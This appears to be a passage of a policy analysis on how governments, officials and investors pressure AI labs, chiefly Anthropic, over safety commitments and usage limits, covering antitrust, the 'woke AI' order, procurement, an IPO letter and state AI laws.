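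A formal antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the idea. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators on what labs may discuss. Guidance would help a lab's lawyers but wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Antitrust is the easiest anti-ESG tool to use against AI safety commitments. It needs no new law, and federal law lets state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents, as they did over coal. But it threatens only commitments that companies make jointly, and Anthropic set its two usage limits alone.

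### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) summarises its two principles. Models the government buys must be truthful and indicate uncertainty, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

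A White House memo that December told agencies to put these principles into new contracts, change existing ones, and update their internal rules by 11 March 2026 (GovExec 2025). Representative Harriet Hageman had introduced a bill in September 2025 to write similar requirements into law, and it went to a House committee (Congress.wiki 2025).

Labs responded by testing their own models for political bias. OpenAI published a test in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November with one that gave a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and another AI model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

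Anthropic wrote the questions and used its own model as the main judge, which is some reason to doubt the ranking, although Anthropic placed behind two rivals. The test also measures only whether answers are equally helpful, so a model could get a perfect neutrality score by writing equally good essays for a true claim and a false one.

Three months after Anthropic's good score, Trump still attacked the company as "woke" over its usage limits, which are unrelated to whether Claude writes balanced essays.

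A buyer can win concessions from a company that an investor can't. The company loses revenue when a customer leaves, whereas shares sold by a pension fund are simply bought by someone else. The customer can also state exactly what would bring it back. And a buyer has an obvious reason to care about the product, which a treasurer selling index shares lacks. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* summarises the administration's argument that it can't depend on a supplier that "reserves the right to say no".

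Even so, one buyer can rarely determine what a lab sells to everyone else. Losing 1% of its other customers by changing Claude to suit the Pentagon would cost Anthropic about $470 million a year at its May 2026 revenue. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. It makes more sense to sell the government a separate version, as Anthropic was already doing for national security agencies. States buy far less than the Pentagon, so their demands are even less likely to change a lab's main product.

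### Are safety positions just a strategy?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, and said its real agenda was "to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

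404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Amodei replied by pointing to Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI plans and to studies that found its models no more politically biased than others. He also said Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the biggest labs. That answers the charge about startups but doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a lab that already publishes safety policies pays less to comply with such a law than a large rival that doesn't. 404 Media thought many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that talk of danger makes labs seem more powerful, but it also noted that Sacks and Musk had business interests of their own.

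The timing of safety statements sometimes looks convenient. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company had just raised $65 billion. When a company says its product could change the world, it also tells investors that the product may be worth a great deal.

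The usage limits are better evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic kept them when it believed the government's response could cost it billions of dollars. The limits also attracted new users, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that in February. Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is evidence against its sincerity. It probably believes what it says about risk and also benefits from saying it.

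For the courts, motive may not matter much, since companies are free to lobby for laws that help them.

### Pressure for stricter safety

Democratic officials have used investor pressure on AI companies more openly than Republican ones. In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). He oversees pension funds that hold about $330 billion for more than 750,000 people. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that he based his request on Amodei's own warnings that some models could become uncontrollable. He also argued that a catastrophe after the listing could crash the share price, much as BlackRock once argued that climate change was a financial risk.

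Levine had little leverage. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, citing CNBC, put the city's stake in Anthropic at under $10 million, about a thousandth of a percent of the company at its May valuation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened talks with him. The company published its prospectus less than two weeks after his letter. Levine repeated his warning on 2 November, and the shares began trading on the 19th.

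The same week as Levine's letter, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the same level of access as Anthropic's own employees. That was a real concession to safety, but Levine can't take much credit for it because Amodei had proposed outside evaluators in September, with support from Altman and Musk.

Levine had even less success with SpaceX. In May he, the New York State comptroller and the head of California's largest pension fund objected to Musk's control of the company. The NYC Comptroller (2026) put their combined assets at more than $1 trillion. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Musk never answered, and investors had already asked for more shares than SpaceX was selling. If the funds holding that $1 trillion had all refused to buy, SpaceX's required return would have risen by less than two basis points, according to the exclusion formula with the same inputs as for the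 imagined lab. On a $75 billion sale, that comes to roughly $260 million.

Democrats have also adopted the idea behind the blacklists. Levine's predecessor, Brad Lander, wanted the city to drop BlackRock, Fidelity and PanAgora for doing too little about the climate (Pension Policy International's *US. Mark Levine’s Priorities at the NYC Pension System*). In January 2024 a California state senator, Steve Padilla, introduced a bill that would let state agencies refuse to work with "unethical" AI companies (The Verge's *California senator files bill prohibiting agencies from working with unethical AI companies*). Whoever wrote the standards would face Idaho's problem of defining a good model, though a rule requiring labs to test for certain dangers is easier to check than one about neutrality.

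States that want AI labs to be more cautious can simply require it. By August 2026 Illinois and New York had passed safety laws for AI developers, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). In November, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)). Texas could hardly pass a law ordering a lab to let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance, so opponents of safety positions depend more on indirect pressure.

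Local governments may matter more to labs than any treasurer. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics thinks the more immediate threat to AI companies comes from local limits on data centres. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* that at least 76 places have tried to halt or ban them, and that 71% of Americans don't want one nearby. But these limits hurt labs regardless of their safety positions.

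### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Committees can then demand documents about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI hearings and subpoenas. In March 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, planned a measure to stop federal agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers (Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026)). Such a bill now has a better chance of reaching the House floor, but Trump could veto it. He also keeps control of federal purchasing until January 2029, and the Texas comptroller doesn't answer to Congress.

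A temporary loss of profits lowers a lab's value much less than a permanent one. A lab might be worth $1.75 trillion, with payments to owners growing 5% a year and investors requiring a 10% return. If a hostile government cost it 6% of its profits forever, its value would fall by 6%, or $105 billion. If the loss lasted only two years, its value would fall by about 0.5%, or $9 billion, because most of its value comes from profits in later years. The smaller figure assumes that lost customers come back, and Bud Light's did not.

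A lab that gives in faces the same calculation. Dropping a usage limit might please the Pentagon for two years, but customers, staff and a future Democratic administration could hold it against the lab for much longer.
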